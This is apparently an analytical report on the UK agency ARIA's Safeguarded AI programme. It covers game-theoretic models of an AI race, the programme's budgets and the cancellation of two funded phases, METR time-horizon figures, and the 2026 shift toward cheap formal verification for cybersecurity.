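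If a country accelerates while its rival stays cautious, its chance of coming first rises from 0.5 to 1 − x, where x is the rival's remaining chance. If coming first is worth A and coming second is worth B, the country gains (0.5 − x)(A − B) but loses c from the danger. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if the gain is larger than c, and a coordination game with the same two equilibria as a stag hunt if c is larger. If A = 100, B = 20 and x = 0.1, for example, the gain is 0.4 × 80 = 32, so cooperation is stable only if each country would lose more than 32 from the danger. If an agreement to share the benefits raised B to 80, the gain would fall to 8. Sharing arrangements could therefore do as much for cooperation as better safety technology, but none of the 2024 programme's three demonstrations would have tested whether a winner would share.

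Losing to a mainstream rival, which leaves the loser with 10%, is a separate danger. Joint safety is an equilibrium whatever that figure is, because neither player can lose this way if both choose the safe path. But the figure does change how sure each player must be that the other will choose safety before doing the same. If the loser kept 50% instead, each would need to be only about 41% sure. Reassuring rivals that they would survive defeat could therefore make them more willing to take the safe path.

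### Rivals who differ

Dalrymple's players are identical and hold the same beliefs. Suppose instead that one puts the accident risk of mainstream AI at 50% and the other at 20%. The more optimistic player expects 0.79 from racing against a safe rival and 0.66 from joint safety, so it races. If the more cautious player knows this, it does best to race too, because it expects 0.28 from racing and 0.08 from staying safe. One optimistic player can therefore prevent an agreement that the other wants. Abraham and colleagues similarly conclude that cooperation needs a shared assessment of the danger, and they list differing perceptions among the limits of their model.

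The players might also start from different positions. Suppose one would win 80% of the time if both made the same choice, but a mainstream player would still beat a safe one 95% of the time, regardless of who started ahead. The leader would then need to be about 69% sure that the rival would choose safety before doing the same, while the laggard would need to be only about 29% sure. The leader gives up more by cooperating because it would probably win a race between two mainstream designs.

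Experimental evidence suggests that laggards may still be a problem. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), players choose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development, and falling behind makes them more likely to choose unsafe development. The unsafe choice yields more in every round but adds to a risk of losing everything. Two players who are always unsafe do worse than two who are always safe once the accumulated risk can exceed about 13%. Dalrymple's model omits the effect of falling behind because a laggard in it chooses only once and cannot react.

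### Watching a rival over time

Real developers can slow down, watch each other and change their minds. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that continually choose how fast to develop AI while safety research advances at a fixed speed. Whenever the leading firm's AI is ahead of what safety research can handle, a disaster could end both firms' profits.

They find the same order of outcomes as in Dalrymple's model. At low risk, the firms race. At intermediate risk, both racing and keeping pace with safety research are equilibria. At high risk, perpetual racing is no longer an equilibrium, but keeping pace still is. Because the two models are built very differently, this agreement supports the general shape of Dalrymple's argument, but not his particular numbers.

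In the simplest case, the annual risk of disaster is constant whenever AI is ahead of safety research. Let a be the rate at which racing raises a firm's own profit, b the rate at which a racing rival lowers it, and g the speed of safety research as a fraction of the fastest possible AI development. The boundaries between the three outcomes are then at annual risks of (1 − g)(a − b) and (1 − g)a.

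For example, let a = 10% a year and b = 8%. If safety research moves at half the speed of AI development, the boundaries are 1% and 5%, so at an annual risk of 3% the firms might either race or cooperate. If safety research moves at three-quarters the speed of AI development, the boundaries fall to 0.5% and 2.5%, and perpetual racing is no longer an equilibrium at the same 3% risk. A firm gives up less by waiting for safety research when it moves quickly, which is a good strategic reason to fund it.

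This works only if safety research has not already fallen too far behind. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a leading firm that is only slightly ahead of safety research may pause while the other firm catches up, and both then keep pace with safety research. A leader that is far ahead of safety research keeps racing, because waiting would sacrifice too much growth and would not remove the danger soon enough. A safety programme that arrives late could therefore fail to change the race even if its technology works.

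Cooperation over time also depends on finding out when a rival cheats. Abraham and colleagues describe an arrangement in which both countries develop AI at the normal pace until one accelerates, after which both accelerate permanently. This threat deters cheating only if each country can see what the other is doing. Fudenberg and Koh study a delay between building a model and releasing it, during which the rival cannot see the model. A longer delay lets a cheating firm build a bigger lead before the other can respond.

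In the example above, with safety research at half speed and a discount rate of 5%, cooperation could survive a delay of about 14 years if the annual risk is 3%, but only about three years if it is 1.5%. Real companies release models much sooner than that, so these invented numbers are a poor guide to actual deadlines. They do show that rivals who think the danger is smaller need to watch each other more closely.

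Fudenberg and Koh's earlier paper, *Racing to Ruin* (2026), treats stopping as irreversible. When the risk is high, each firm wants to stop if and only if its rival stops. If the firms cannot monitor each other well, they end up in a war of attrition, in which each holds out in the hope that the other will stop first. Both may then continue for some time, even though neither wants to continue alone.

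Dalrymple's shared platform for checking certificates was meant to supply some of the missing trust. But a valid certificate proves something only about the system it covers, so it cannot rule out that the rival is running another, uncertified system in a secret data centre. Ruling that out would take inspections, or some way to monitor the large quantities of chips and electricity that training requires.

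In the later version of the 2024 thesis, Dalrymple proposed joint workshops, research visits and information-sharing with other countries. These could help build trust, but he gave priority to countries whose citizens do not need British security clearance to study sensitive technologies. That group includes the United States but not China, so the plan would have done less to build trust between those two countries, the most likely to be racing.

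### Why Dalrymple gave up on a joint slowdown

By July 2026 Dalrymple thought it was too late for this strategy. He told The Cognitive Revolution that in his work from 2022 to 2025 he had assumed that everyone with enough computing power to be dangerous would eventually use AI safely. He still considered the technology feasible, but no longer thought a general slowdown made sense for the players. One reason was a Chinese effort to make advanced chips without machines from the Dutch company ASML. He argued that even if the effort failed, Chinese leaders had enough reason to expect success that they would be unwilling to slow down.

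He also said that some companies and governments would now rather race than have everyone slow down, which is a deadlock. He thought that coordination would be "very easy" if everyone believed that the risk of catastrophe was at least 50%. That is too optimistic by his own model, in which each player must still be 57% sure that the other will cooperate when the risk is 50%. He also thought that perceived risk had been falling since about 2024, and his own estimate of the chance of doom was now below 5%. If mainstream AI's accident risk were that low, his model would give a prisoner's dilemma even at a discount rate of 1%.

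ARIA had reached a similar judgement about international consensus in the 2026 thesis. Dalrymple still thought that the United States and China could agree to let only vetted organisations use the most capable models. Such an agreement would reduce misuse without requiring either country to slow its development.

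## The funded phases of 2024 and 2025, and why two were cancelled

ARIA opened its first funding call for the 2024 plan in April 2024 and its last in June 2025. Dalrymple revised the thesis twice during 2024, keeping its aims but changing how ARIA would fund the work. ARIA then cancelled the two phases that would have produced the Machine Learning and Applications demonstrations. It stopped the second phase of Machine Learning in autumn 2025 and the second phase of Applications in early 2026.

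### The calls and their budgets

ARIA divided most areas into two phases so it could look at early results before committing the rest of the money. The table combines information from Dalrymple's Theory, Applications, sociotechnical and software calls, and his Machine Learning calls of April and June 2025. The number of Applications teams comes from the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI*, and the number of sociotechnical teams comes from ARIA.

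| Phase | Call opened | Budget | Teams | Task | Due at the end of the phase or at review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theory, Phase 1 | April 2024 | Up to £3.5m | 10 to 16 planned | Solve separate problems that the modelling language might depend on | Results for a funding decision in March 2025 |
| Theory, Phase 2 | Planned for 2025 | About £1.9m | Not fixed | Combine the results | One definition of the language, by September 2026 |
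| Applications, Phase 1 | August 2024 | £5.4m | 9 | Study customers' needs and write models and specifications by hand | Test problems, data and a credible route to deployment, by March 2026 |
| Applications, Phase 2 (cancelled) | Planned for about a year later | £8.2m or £8.4m | 2 to 4 planned | Build a proof of concept, then a product | Products or pilots by the end of 2027 |
| Sociotechnical Integration, Phase 1 | October 2024 | £3.4m | 6 | Find ways for people to set acceptable risks and govern the technology | Theories, software or decision-making rules, within 18 months |
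| Sociotechnical Integration, Phase 2 | Planned for late 2026 | £1m | Not fixed | Evaluate the effects on society | Not fixed |
| Backend and Human-Computer Interface | February 2025 | £14.2m | 3 to 6 planned | Build the software platform | After 12 months, defined requirements and a few tested interfaces |
| Machine Learning, Phase 1 | April 2025 | £1m | Up to 5 | Spend 3.5 months writing a full proposal | A technical plan, an organisational plan and pledges of £3.6m from other funders |
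| Machine Learning, Phase 2 (cancelled) | June 2025 | £18m | 1 non-profit | Develop the AI components and train certified controllers | A certified controller that beats uncertified ones, by the end of 2027 |

The Applications call gives two different budget figures for its second phase. With the higher one, the planned budgets total £56.8m of the programme's £59m. The two cancelled phases account for £26.4m, or about 45% of the whole programme. ARIA kept this money and, according to Ammann, redirected the £18m for Machine Learning to the tooling work.

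Theory started with many small projects because the mathematicians Dalrymple needed worked in separate groups that did not know each other's concepts. He asked each team to take on one problem that the final language might depend on, and let them switch if it proved badly framed or too hard. In the second phase, a single lead author would turn the results into a dissertation-length definition. He also invited people who make teaching videos and interactive tutorials to apply, so that engineers could learn the more obscure mathematics.

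The software teams had the largest budget of any area that ARIA kept, with contracts of 27 or 30 months. To pass the 12-month review, the backend teams had to show that they could find out and define what the Theory teams needed, and the interface teams had to design and test a small set of features. These conditions were reasonable for the first year of a large software project, but a team could meet them before anyone had checked a safety proof on the platform.

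### Why Applications moved forward

In the first version of the thesis, the call for applications came last. Early readers worried that the tools might not suit real users, and in version 1.1 Dalrymple moved the call to second place, straight after Theory. He hoped to open it in May 2024, but it did not open until August.

The new order let customers influence the tools before anyone had built them. Dalrymple wanted applications from developers who would make products and from organisations that might use them. The developers would write models and specifications by hand and arrange them into a series of test problems, from simple to complex. The rest of the programme would use these problems as benchmarks.

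This was a sensible change. If grid operators turned out to need an answer within a second, for example, it would be much better to learn this before choosing a proof method than after building the software. But the change also meant that the teams spent part of their time preparing benchmarks for machine learning systems that ARIA later decided not to fund.

In version 1.2, in August 2024, Dalrymple also replaced the separate parts of Machine Learning with one large award and moved the sociotechnical work from Machine Learning to Scaffolding. He thought this work was necessary for any successful application, and that several academic groups could do it better in the open than one organisation working in secret. The move unintentionally protected the sociotechnical teams' funding when ARIA cancelled Machine Learning.

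One of their possible subjects was how people could set limits on risk that reflect more than an average. Regulators of nuclear power and aviation use risk curves, which give the highest acceptable frequency of accidents for each number of deaths. Suppose a curve allows an accident that kills at least one person once every 100 years, and one that kills at least 100 people once every 100,000 years. A controller that causes a single death every 200 years would pass, but a controller whose only accidents kill 100 people every 50,000 years would fail, although it would kill fewer people on average. A single limit on the probability of harm, as in Dalrymple's sample specification, could not express this preference.

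The six teams ARIA chose worked on varied subjects. At the University of Warwick, Markus Brill studied how to combine different people's preferences about safety. Cullen O'Keefe, of the Institute for Law & AI, worked on AI systems that follow the law. Researchers at the University of Birmingham and CISPA, a German centre for information security, looked for ways to verify an AI system without exposing private information. Alex Petropoulos, of the Centre for Future Generations, studied how to govern organisations that develop advanced AI. Dalrymple had expected some of this research to shape the rules of the new Machine Learning non-profit, so the cancellation left that research without its first intended user.

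### One organisation for £18m

In the first phase of the Machine Learning competition, ARIA offered up to five teams a share of £1m to spend 3.5 months preparing a proposal. Each team would have the equivalent of one or two full-time staff. Anyone could enter the second phase, even if they had not received this money.

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning who had helped write *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, was the programme's Scientific Director. He mainly advised on the competition, while Dalrymple made the final choice. Each funded team could discuss its ideas with them at least twice, for about 90 minutes each time. Promising teams that had missed the first deadline could also meet them.

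Dalrymple allowed applicants for the £18m up to 10 pages for technical questions and up to 40 for questions about the organisation. Applicants had to explain how they would choose and replace board members, protect their work from theft, keep their non-profit status and pay for their research after ARIA's money ran out. These safeguards against misuse also made the project much harder to start. The winner would have had two years, from the beginning of 2026, to set up a secure new institution and do research that nobody had done before.

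The rest of the programme was to rely on this one organisation, which would approve the requirements for the software platform in May 2026, train controllers for the Applications teams, and take over maintenance of the platform's code in 2027. When ARIA cancelled the award, it had to find others to do this work or go without it.

### What the early application teams found

The best-documented application project is SAILS, short for Safeguarded AI for Logistics and Supply Chain Management. It concerns the supply of medicines, where a mistake can leave patients without treatment or a company with expired stock. Dei Vilkinsons and Ciaran Morinan of the start-up HASH lead the project. According to ARIA, they interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains, built a library of mathematical models of the processes involved and identified the most promising uses of safeguarded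 AI.

In May 2026 Vilkinsons wrote that HASH was working with chemical and pharmaceutical companies to develop and test tools, following earlier work with the University of Oxford. He was also looking for partners in other industries. The work with these companies is good evidence that companies are interested enough to take part, which was one of the main things Phase 1 had to find out. Neither he nor ARIA gives a measured saving or a proven limit on the risk of a shortage, so the project has not yet shown that a guarantee improves the supply of medicines.

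A second project, SAGEflex, shows why a guarantee might be valuable. The University of Oxford describes it as a plan to coordinate millions of electric cars, heat pumps and batteries on Britain's power grid. There are too many devices for one central controller, so the researchers want each device to learn its own behaviour while adapting to the others, a method called multi-agent reinforcement learning. Electricity companies have not adopted this method because nobody has been able to guarantee that it is safe.

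Proving each device safe by itself would not be enough, because devices that are safe alone can be unsafe together. Suppose 20 houses share a 100-kilowatt cable, and each has a 7-kilowatt car charger. One charger is safe, but if all 20 switch on at once when the price of electricity falls, they use 140 kilowatts and overload the cable. The specification must therefore cover the whole street, and the proof must cover every combination of devices that might switch on.

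The SAGEflex team planned to write such specifications, along with a series of test problems and software for comparing controllers. Another Oxford team planned to calculate the risks of using AI to manage business processes. The university announced the projects' aims but no results, so they illustrate the problems the programme's second phase would have had to solve without showing that anyone can solve them.

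### How ARIA stopped the Machine Learning award

Applications for the £18m were due by 1 October 2025. Close to that date, Dalrymple told Ammann and ARIA's chief technology officer that he would probably not choose any of the applicants. The chief technology officer replied, "What if we just stop it right now?" Dalrymple had not realised this was possible, but he quickly agreed, and so did the chief executive. ARIA published Dalrymple's account of the decision on 28 November 2025, eleven days after it had planned to notify the applicants.

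In April, Dalrymple worried that no team would be good enough. By the autumn, he doubted that even a good team was worth £18m, because he expected ordinary frontier models to soon have many of the abilities the team would develop.

Vilkinsons gives a similar explanation. People in the programme initially thought they would have to retrain frontier models before they could use the mathematical toolkit, but later concluded that this was unnecessary. He still thinks specialised AI for building world models is an important problem, and HASH has continued to invest in it. At least one of the programme's teams therefore did not expect general progress to solve the whole problem.

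### How fast AI was improving

Dalrymple said that every frontier model of the previous 12 months had been more capable than he expected. His numerical evidence came from METR, a non-profit that measures the length of tasks AI systems can complete. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task it is expected to complete half the time. METR measures task length by the time a human expert would need, regardless of how long the AI system takes.

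To measure this, METR's researchers collect more than a hundred software tasks and estimate how long each takes a human expert, in many cases by timing people. They then give the same tasks to an AI agent and record which ones it completes. As Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains, they fit a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the logarithm of the human time. The curve can be written as

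P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵝ),

where t is the human time for the task, h is the 50% horizon and β describes how quickly success becomes less likely as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is 1/2. If β is 1 and the horizon is two hours, the model has a 20% chance on an eight-hour task and an 80% chance on a half-hour task. A two-hour horizon therefore does not mean that the model can reliably do everything an expert does in two hours.

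METR originally found that horizons had been doubling about every seven months, or growing 3.3-fold a year. The table compares that trend with later figures from a review of METR's work, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*.

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | Seven-month trend, starting from the first row |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 50 minutes | 50 minutes |
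| o3 | April 2025 | Nearly 2 hours | About 1 hour |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours | About 2¾ hours |

By the time of the decision, o3 had reached roughly twice what the old trend predicted. Claude Opus 4.6, released later, reached more than four times the predicted level. Dalrymple therefore acted on weaker evidence than Ammann had when she wrote the 2026 thesis, and the later evidence supported him.

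METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) updated the measurements with a larger set of 228 tasks. It estimated that time horizons for models since 2023 had doubled every 131 days, or grown about sevenfold a year. A post on the forum LessWrong, *METR time horizons now 10x/year*, puts recent growth at about tenfold a year and predicts that it will slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizeable share of companies' spending on computing.

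The highest time-horizon estimates are the least precise. Only 31 of the 228 tasks take a person eight hours or more, and METR had measured human times for only five of those. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) notes that the best models were already close to completing the whole set. At that point, a model's estimated horizon depends on a few failures and the shape of the fitted curve. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that fixing one mistake in the calculation reduced recent models' estimated horizons by up to 20%. But an error of that size would not change ARIA's argument. A 20% reduction would still leave Claude Opus 4.6 at about 9½ hours, more than three times the old trend.

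Ammann also cites the Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research organisation Epoch AI. The index combines results from many tests by estimating how capable each model is and how difficult each test is. It can compare an old model with a new one even if they were run on different tests, because other models have been run on both sets. It covers more kinds of ability than METR's software tasks, but its units, unlike hours of work, have no everyday meaning. Ammann gives no scores from the index, so it adds little to her case beyond a second measure of general progress.

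Her more concrete example is MirrorCode, a test in which Claude Opus 4.6 rebuilt a 16,000-line bioinformatics toolkit without human help. The testers estimated that a human engineer would have needed 2 to 17 weeks. Even two working weeks, or 80 hours, is more than six times the model's METR horizon. One likely reason for the gap is that the AI system can compare its rebuilt program with the original to find and correct its mistakes.

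### Would the needed abilities arrive anyway?

Faster progress weakened the case for a specialised team. Suppose the team had started in January 2026 with the best model available and spent two years adapting it. By the end, new general-purpose models would have horizons about 11 times as long if horizons doubled every seven months, or about 48 times as long if they doubled every 131 days. The team would have had to make up that difference through its special training or keep repeating its work on newer models.

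But METR's figures measure general software skill, and the Machine Learning area had four objectives:

- building world models that people can audit;
- drawing correct conclusions from those models efficiently;
- verifying that an action or plan is safe;
- training controllers that perform well and satisfy a specification.

ARIA's argument is most convincing for verification. A proof checker rejects incorrect proofs, so an AI system that fails half the time can try again. If each attempt had an independent 50% chance of success, at least one of ten would succeed about 99.9% of the time (1 − 0.5¹⁰). Real attempts are not independent, because a model may repeat the same mistake, but the checker still makes a 50% horizon much more useful here than in work where nobody notices the failures. The checker also helps with the second objective whenever the conclusion comes with a proof.

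World models have no such checker, so general progress would speed up writing them much more than auditing them. Specialised training might have helped with auditing, for example by teaching an AI system to write shorter models or point out its most doubtful assumptions.

The argument is weakest for training controllers. AI companies have strong commercial reasons to make models that write code and prove theorems, but less reason to make power-grid controllers that a verifier can check. A general-purpose model might learn to design such controllers by itself, and Dalrymple may have expected this, but a longer time horizon on software tasks is only indirect evidence that it will.

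### The second cancellation

ARIA cancelled the second phase of Applications in 2026, before announcing that spring that Ammann would succeed Dalrymple. The notice is undated, but the year can be inferred from its description of the Machine Learning decision as "late last year". The nine existing teams could finish their projects, and ARIA was considering extensions for a few that had made exceptional progress. ARIA would not hold the planned competition to turn two to four of the projects into products, and Applications would concentrate on cybersecurity.

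Part of the reason was again the speed of progress, but this time ARIA also cited open access to dangerous AI. It said the original objective had been to show a way of offering AI to customers that was much less risky than a general-purpose chat service. AI had advanced faster than it expected, ARIA wrote, "falsifying the hypothesis" that high-risk dual-use AI might not become "openly available". Dual-use AI can serve both beneficial and harmful purposes. For example, a model that finds security flaws can help both defenders and attackers.

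The hypothesis mattered because a gatekeeper cannot stop a criminal who can use a similar model directly. While companies restricted access, each successful application would have helped them earn money without offering open access. Once anyone could use such models, defending computers against attack became more urgent than showing how a company could contain its model.

"Falsifying" is a strong word for the evidence ARIA gave. ARIA did not name a model, or say how dangerous a model must be to count as high-risk, or whether "openly available" means that people can download the model or only use it through an ordinary service. The difference matters because a company can change or withdraw a service but cannot recall a downloaded model. The statement is reasonable if it means that existing models can already help attackers and many people can use them. It would be too strong if it meant that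 nobody could restrict access to any future model, and in July 2026 Dalrymple himself still thought that governments could limit the most capable models to vetted organisations.

There would also still be a commercial reason for the original applications if powerful AI were widely available, even to criminals, because grid operators and drug companies would still benefit from controllers they could trust. The cancellation therefore left the question of whether guaranteed safe AI adds economic value beyond mainstream AI as open as before.

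There were also practical reasons to stop. The Applications teams were supposed to use tools from the Machine Learning organisation in their second phase, but that organisation would no longer exist. Dalrymple had told ARIA that software projects produce feedback much sooner than physical ones, which matters for a programme that ends in 2027. A team can attack and repair a verified program many times in the period a grid operator might need to approve a single trial.

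### The controller nobody built

The most important result missing from the 2024 programme is a trained controller for a complex system that has a proven limit on its risk and outperforms uncertified controllers. The Machine Learning area was meant to produce one, and an Applications team would then have tried to bring it into use. ARIA stopped both efforts before either could succeed or fail.

The cancellations are therefore not evidence that such a controller is impossible or too expensive. Faster progress in AI does not show that one is practical either, because uncertified controllers improve too. A better general-purpose model might help some engineers find a proof for a grid controller, but it might also help others build an uncertified controller that saves more money. Somebody would have to compare the two on the same grid to know whether the guarantee is worth its cost.

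Some of the material for a first comparison may already exist, since the Applications teams agreed to produce test problems of increasing difficulty and ways to measure performance against current operations. Researchers could give a current frontier model these problems and a proof checker, then ask it for a controller with a certificate and for the best controller it can make without one. If the certified controllers did nearly as well as the uncertified ones on the larger problems, Dalrymple's decision to rely on general progress would look right. If the model could certify controllers only for the smallest problems, the specialised research that ARIA cancelled would still be necessary.

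Such a test would not show whether a new non-profit could have met Dalrymple's standards of governance and security, whether other funders would have contributed the required £3.6m, or whether a grid operator would put a certified controller in charge of real equipment. In the 2026 thesis, Ammann still includes certified control of power grids among the uses she hopes for, although her programme begins with software.

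## The 2026 thesis: cheap verification as a route to resilience

Nora Ammann took over from Dalrymple in spring 2026. According to ARIA's notice, she had in effect already been running the programme alongside him. The Tooling teams kept their contracts, funding and objectives. ARIA also promised an updated thesis, which Ammann published on 20 May.

It is unclear who directs the programme now. ARIA's programme page still listed Ammann as Programme Director on 15 October 2026. By 2 December the page's staff list included neither her nor any other director, although the page still carried the notice of her appointment. Dalrymple was still listed as Technical Advisor, and Agustín Martínez Suñé, who works on formal verification and machine learning, was Science + Technology Lead, the post Ammann held before her promotion. ARIA does not seem to have announced a departure or a successor, and the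 missing entry is only weak evidence that she has left. If the post is vacant, ARIA has little time to fill it, since it plans for its next group of directors to start in May 2027, about eight months before the programme ends.

### AI writes software faster than people can check it

Ammann's thesis starts from the observation that AI agents now write code much faster than anyone can verify that it is correct. She expects the same to happen in science, engineering and decision-making. She argues that society would then suffer preventable security failures and miss out on useful AI systems because nobody trusted them enough to adopt them.

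Ammann's evidence is that Claude Opus 4.6 rebuilt a 16,000-line bioinformatics toolkit in the MirrorCode benchmark. METR funded the benchmark and developed it with Epoch AI, as Rein notes in *MirrorCode* (2026). An AI system has to rebuild an existing program without seeing its source code or using the internet. Epoch AI then runs tests that the system never saw, so it cannot pass by storing a table of the right answers. Claude Opus 4.7 later rebuilt the same toolkit in 14 hours for $251.

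The full benchmark has 25 programs. AI models rebuilt 17 of them perfectly at least once and came within 1% on four more, according to Clark (2026), in *Import AI 466*. The best single model, Claude Opus 4.7, solved 56%. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes a 19-day run on one of the largest programs, which cost $2,600 and had no human help.

Ammann writes that AI agents can produce more software in an hour than human teams used to write in months. The toolkit result supports this only if many agents work at once. The agent took 14 hours to do what would have taken a human engineer 2 to 17 weeks (80 to 680 working hours), so each agent hour replaced about 6 to 49 hours of human work. To match in one hour what five engineers do in three months (about 2,600 hours), a company would need about 50 to 450 such agents. Companies can run that many, so her claim is plausible, but MirrorCode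 did not test it. Epoch AI also warns that a model may have already seen a program's code during training (data contamination).

An AI system in MirrorCode can compare its program with the original, but someone writing a new program has no original and needs some other statement of what the program should do.

Proving code correct has been far slower than writing it. In SoTA Letters' *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone*, Ammann reports that verifying seL4, the small core of an operating system, took about 27 person-years for 9,300 lines of code. At that rate, 16,000 lines would take about 46 person-years. A bioinformatics toolkit is probably easier to verify than an operating system, but even after a big correction for that, the gap between 46 person-years and 14 hours would still be large.

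### From tools to a more resilient society

Ammann expects better tools to make proofs cheaper. Engineers would then verify many more systems, and society would become more resilient to attacks and failures.

She has good evidence that proofs are becoming easier to produce. In 2024, Google DeepMind's AlphaProof reached silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by writing proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. In a 2025 benchmark with more than 12,000 specifications, ordinary AI models wrote verified code for 82% of tasks in one proof language, but for only 44% and 27% in the other two. If the tasks were similarly difficult, the spread suggests that an AI system's success depends heavily on its tools, which supports ARIA's decision to fund them.

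Ammann's most practical example is zlib, a data-compression program found on nearly every computer. A team at the organisation that develops Lean used general-purpose AI, with no special training in proving theorems, to translate zlib into Lean, and proved that decompressing a compressed file always returns the original. But the team did this without ARIA's toolkit, so the programme has to make possible something that better AI models and existing proof software would not achieve together.

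The zlib theorem is also an example of an incomplete specification. A program that copied every file without compressing it would satisfy the theorem. Ammann accepts that writing the right specification for a real system is still hard.

Specifications could limit how much time faster proof search saves. Suppose it takes 10 weeks to write and review a specification and 90 weeks to find the proof. If AI makes the search a hundred times faster, the total falls from 100 weeks to 10.9. Making the search a thousand times faster would reduce it only to about 10.1. After the first speedup, nearly all the remaining time goes into the specification, so further savings have to come from helping people write and review it.

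Cheaper proofs also do not help where nobody has defined precisely what a program means. Strange Attractor's *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* gives the example of COBOL, an old programming language for business. Researchers in the 1990s tried to define it mathematically but admitted that they had covered only 40% of the language. The newsletter also points to systems in which several processes run at once. Researchers lack good frameworks even for stating what such a system should do, so the version of seL4 that runs on several processor cores remains unverified.

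Wider use of verification would make society more resilient if it removed weaknesses faster than attackers could find new ones. Ammann argues that AI which finds bugs helps attackers and defenders about equally, but defenders also need time to install each fix. A proof can rule out a whole class of bugs at once. How much this helps depends on whether attackers have other ways in. If 40% of break-ins use a component that engineers then make secure, break-ins fall by at most 40%, and by only 20% if half of the attackers who would have used that component find another route.

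### What each part of Tooling has to achieve

ARIA has committed all the money for Tooling. Ammann gives each of Tooling's four parts a guiding question, but states a condition of success only for human-AI interaction and sociotechnical integration.

The Theory teams are trying to widen the range of systems that people can model. Engineers already have many modelling languages, such as differential equations for smooth change and Markov processes for random change, but a real power grid needs several at once. Ammann is betting on category theory, a branch of mathematics that studies how different kinds of things fit together. She points out that electronic circuits, program structures and many modelling languages are all what category theory calls diagrams, which are collections of objects related by specific rules. A single foundation might therefore support them all.

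She wants this foundation to place almost no limit on what a model can describe. The set of possible states can be infinite, and can even have infinitely many dimensions. It only has to be σ-compact, which means that a sequence of compact pieces covers it. For a single number, such as a water level, the pieces could be the bounded ranges from −1 to 1, −2 to 2 and so on, which together include every number.

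Ammann lists what the Theory teams should deliver but gives no condition of success for them. The teams should write a reference definition of the languages, including rules for combining models and a format for tracking changes, and build a library of results about combining systems. The original schedule called for one definition by September 2026. Late that month, ARIA's *Funded projects* still listed at least 11 Theory projects as active.

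The bet behind Infrastructure is that developers can now combine decades of work on databases, version control, proof software and compilers into a system designed mainly for AI agents. Today's proof software is designed for people. Ammann wants many agents to explore different lines of proof in parallel and to handle proofs that may be several orders of magnitude larger than any so far. A fair test would give the same agents the same tasks with and without the new system, and compare how many they finish on the same budget.

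Ammann's condition for human-AI interaction is that a few people can "reliably steer, audit, and trust" the work of a much larger fleet of agents, but she does not say how many people or agents. Trust alone would be a poor measure, because a team that approved everything would also score highly. Researchers could instead plant mistakes in specifications and count how many the team finds. If a fleet wrote 1,000 specifications, 50 of them seriously wrong, and reviewers caught 90% of the mistakes, five wrong specifications would remain, and agents might then find valid proofs for all five.

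Sociotechnical integration has the most demanding condition. The specifications must be "defensibly close to what affected publics would endorse on reflection", and the institutions that rely on verified systems must have enough legitimacy and accountability to act on them. Nobody can directly observe what people would endorse, but a panel of randomly chosen people who had studied a specification could provide some evidence. The programme cannot give a regulator legitimacy.

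A more tractable problem in this area is how a regulator can confirm that a manufacturer's proof applies to the system actually in use, not an earlier version. Companies may also want to show that a system is safe without revealing how it works. Ammann suggests adapting methods from supply-chain security and zero-knowledge proofs. She notes that the value of a proof depends on how many parties are willing to act on it, so this work matters for adoption as well as fairness.

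### What would count as success by the end of 2027

In the narrow sense, the programme succeeds if it produces "credible proof points" before it ends. These are persuasive demonstrations, which may or may not include mathematical proofs. The Applications teams must show AI-enabled verification working on important systems, and the toolkit must make those demonstrations possible.

The part about the toolkit may be harder to satisfy. In her letter, Ammann encouraged applicants for the cybersecurity funding to use "whatever AI and tooling you can get your hands on". This is a sensible way to get results quickly, but it means the teams could succeed with software that ARIA did not fund. To show that the toolkit mattered, a team would have to use it to complete a proof that the same AI models had failed to complete with other tools.

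Ammann looks for application areas whose benefits could eventually reach hundreds of millions of pounds a year, but she sets no numerical threshold for a credible demonstration. She plans to keep revising what counts as ambitious as AI improves. This is reasonable, because a fixed target could become trivial within months. But it also lets ARIA choose its targets after seeing what is achievable, so an outsider can judge success only if ARIA publishes each target before work on it begins.

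Beyond this narrow test, Ammann describes three ways in which the programme could have an impact. She calls them direct, ecosystem and discursive.

Direct impact comes from the verified systems, starting with cybersecurity. Ammann says that real users should be able to compare them with the systems they already have. Good evidence of direct impact by the end of 2027 would be that an operator uses a verified component in its normal work, and that attackers have failed to exploit a kind of fault that had let them into the old one. If a team published a proof but no operator used the component, that would show only that the team had met its technical goal.

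Ecosystem impact would come from other people using the toolkit. If verification becomes cheap enough, researchers and companies outside the programme might build more important applications than ARIA's own teams. Early signs by late 2027 would be outside developers contributing code and using the toolkit in their own projects. A better test will be whether others maintain the software in 2028 and 2029, after ARIA's money has run out.

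More specifically, Dalrymple hopes that AI companies will train their models on tasks from the toolkit. He told ARIA that the companies want difficult new training tasks, and that the toolkit could supply some, such as verifying a firewall. Models trained on these tasks would become better at using the toolkit, making the toolkit more useful once the companies released them. The improvement in models would be easy to test by comparing them before and after training. But the training might also improve other kinds of reasoning, including some that help attackers.

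Discursive impact means changing what experts believe is possible. Ammann expects it to build slowly, as people who work on AI safety, engineering, governance and technical standards see systems with quantitative guarantees in use. For example, a standards body might require machine-checked proofs for some kinds of equipment. That is unlikely before the first demonstrations are complete, so 2028 is probably the earliest useful date to look for such changes. Experts may also change their minds because of zlib and other work that ARIA did not fund, but the change would count as evidence for the programme if they cited its systems as their reason.

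### Will AI remain steerable until 2030?

Ammann acknowledges that the programme is a set of bets about a field that keeps changing. The most important open question is whether to assume that frontier models will remain "reasonably steerable through 2030", so that people can still direct them to do useful work. Proof checking lets people use AI without trusting it blindly, but Ammann accepts that how much AI can help still depends on how reliable and well aligned it is.

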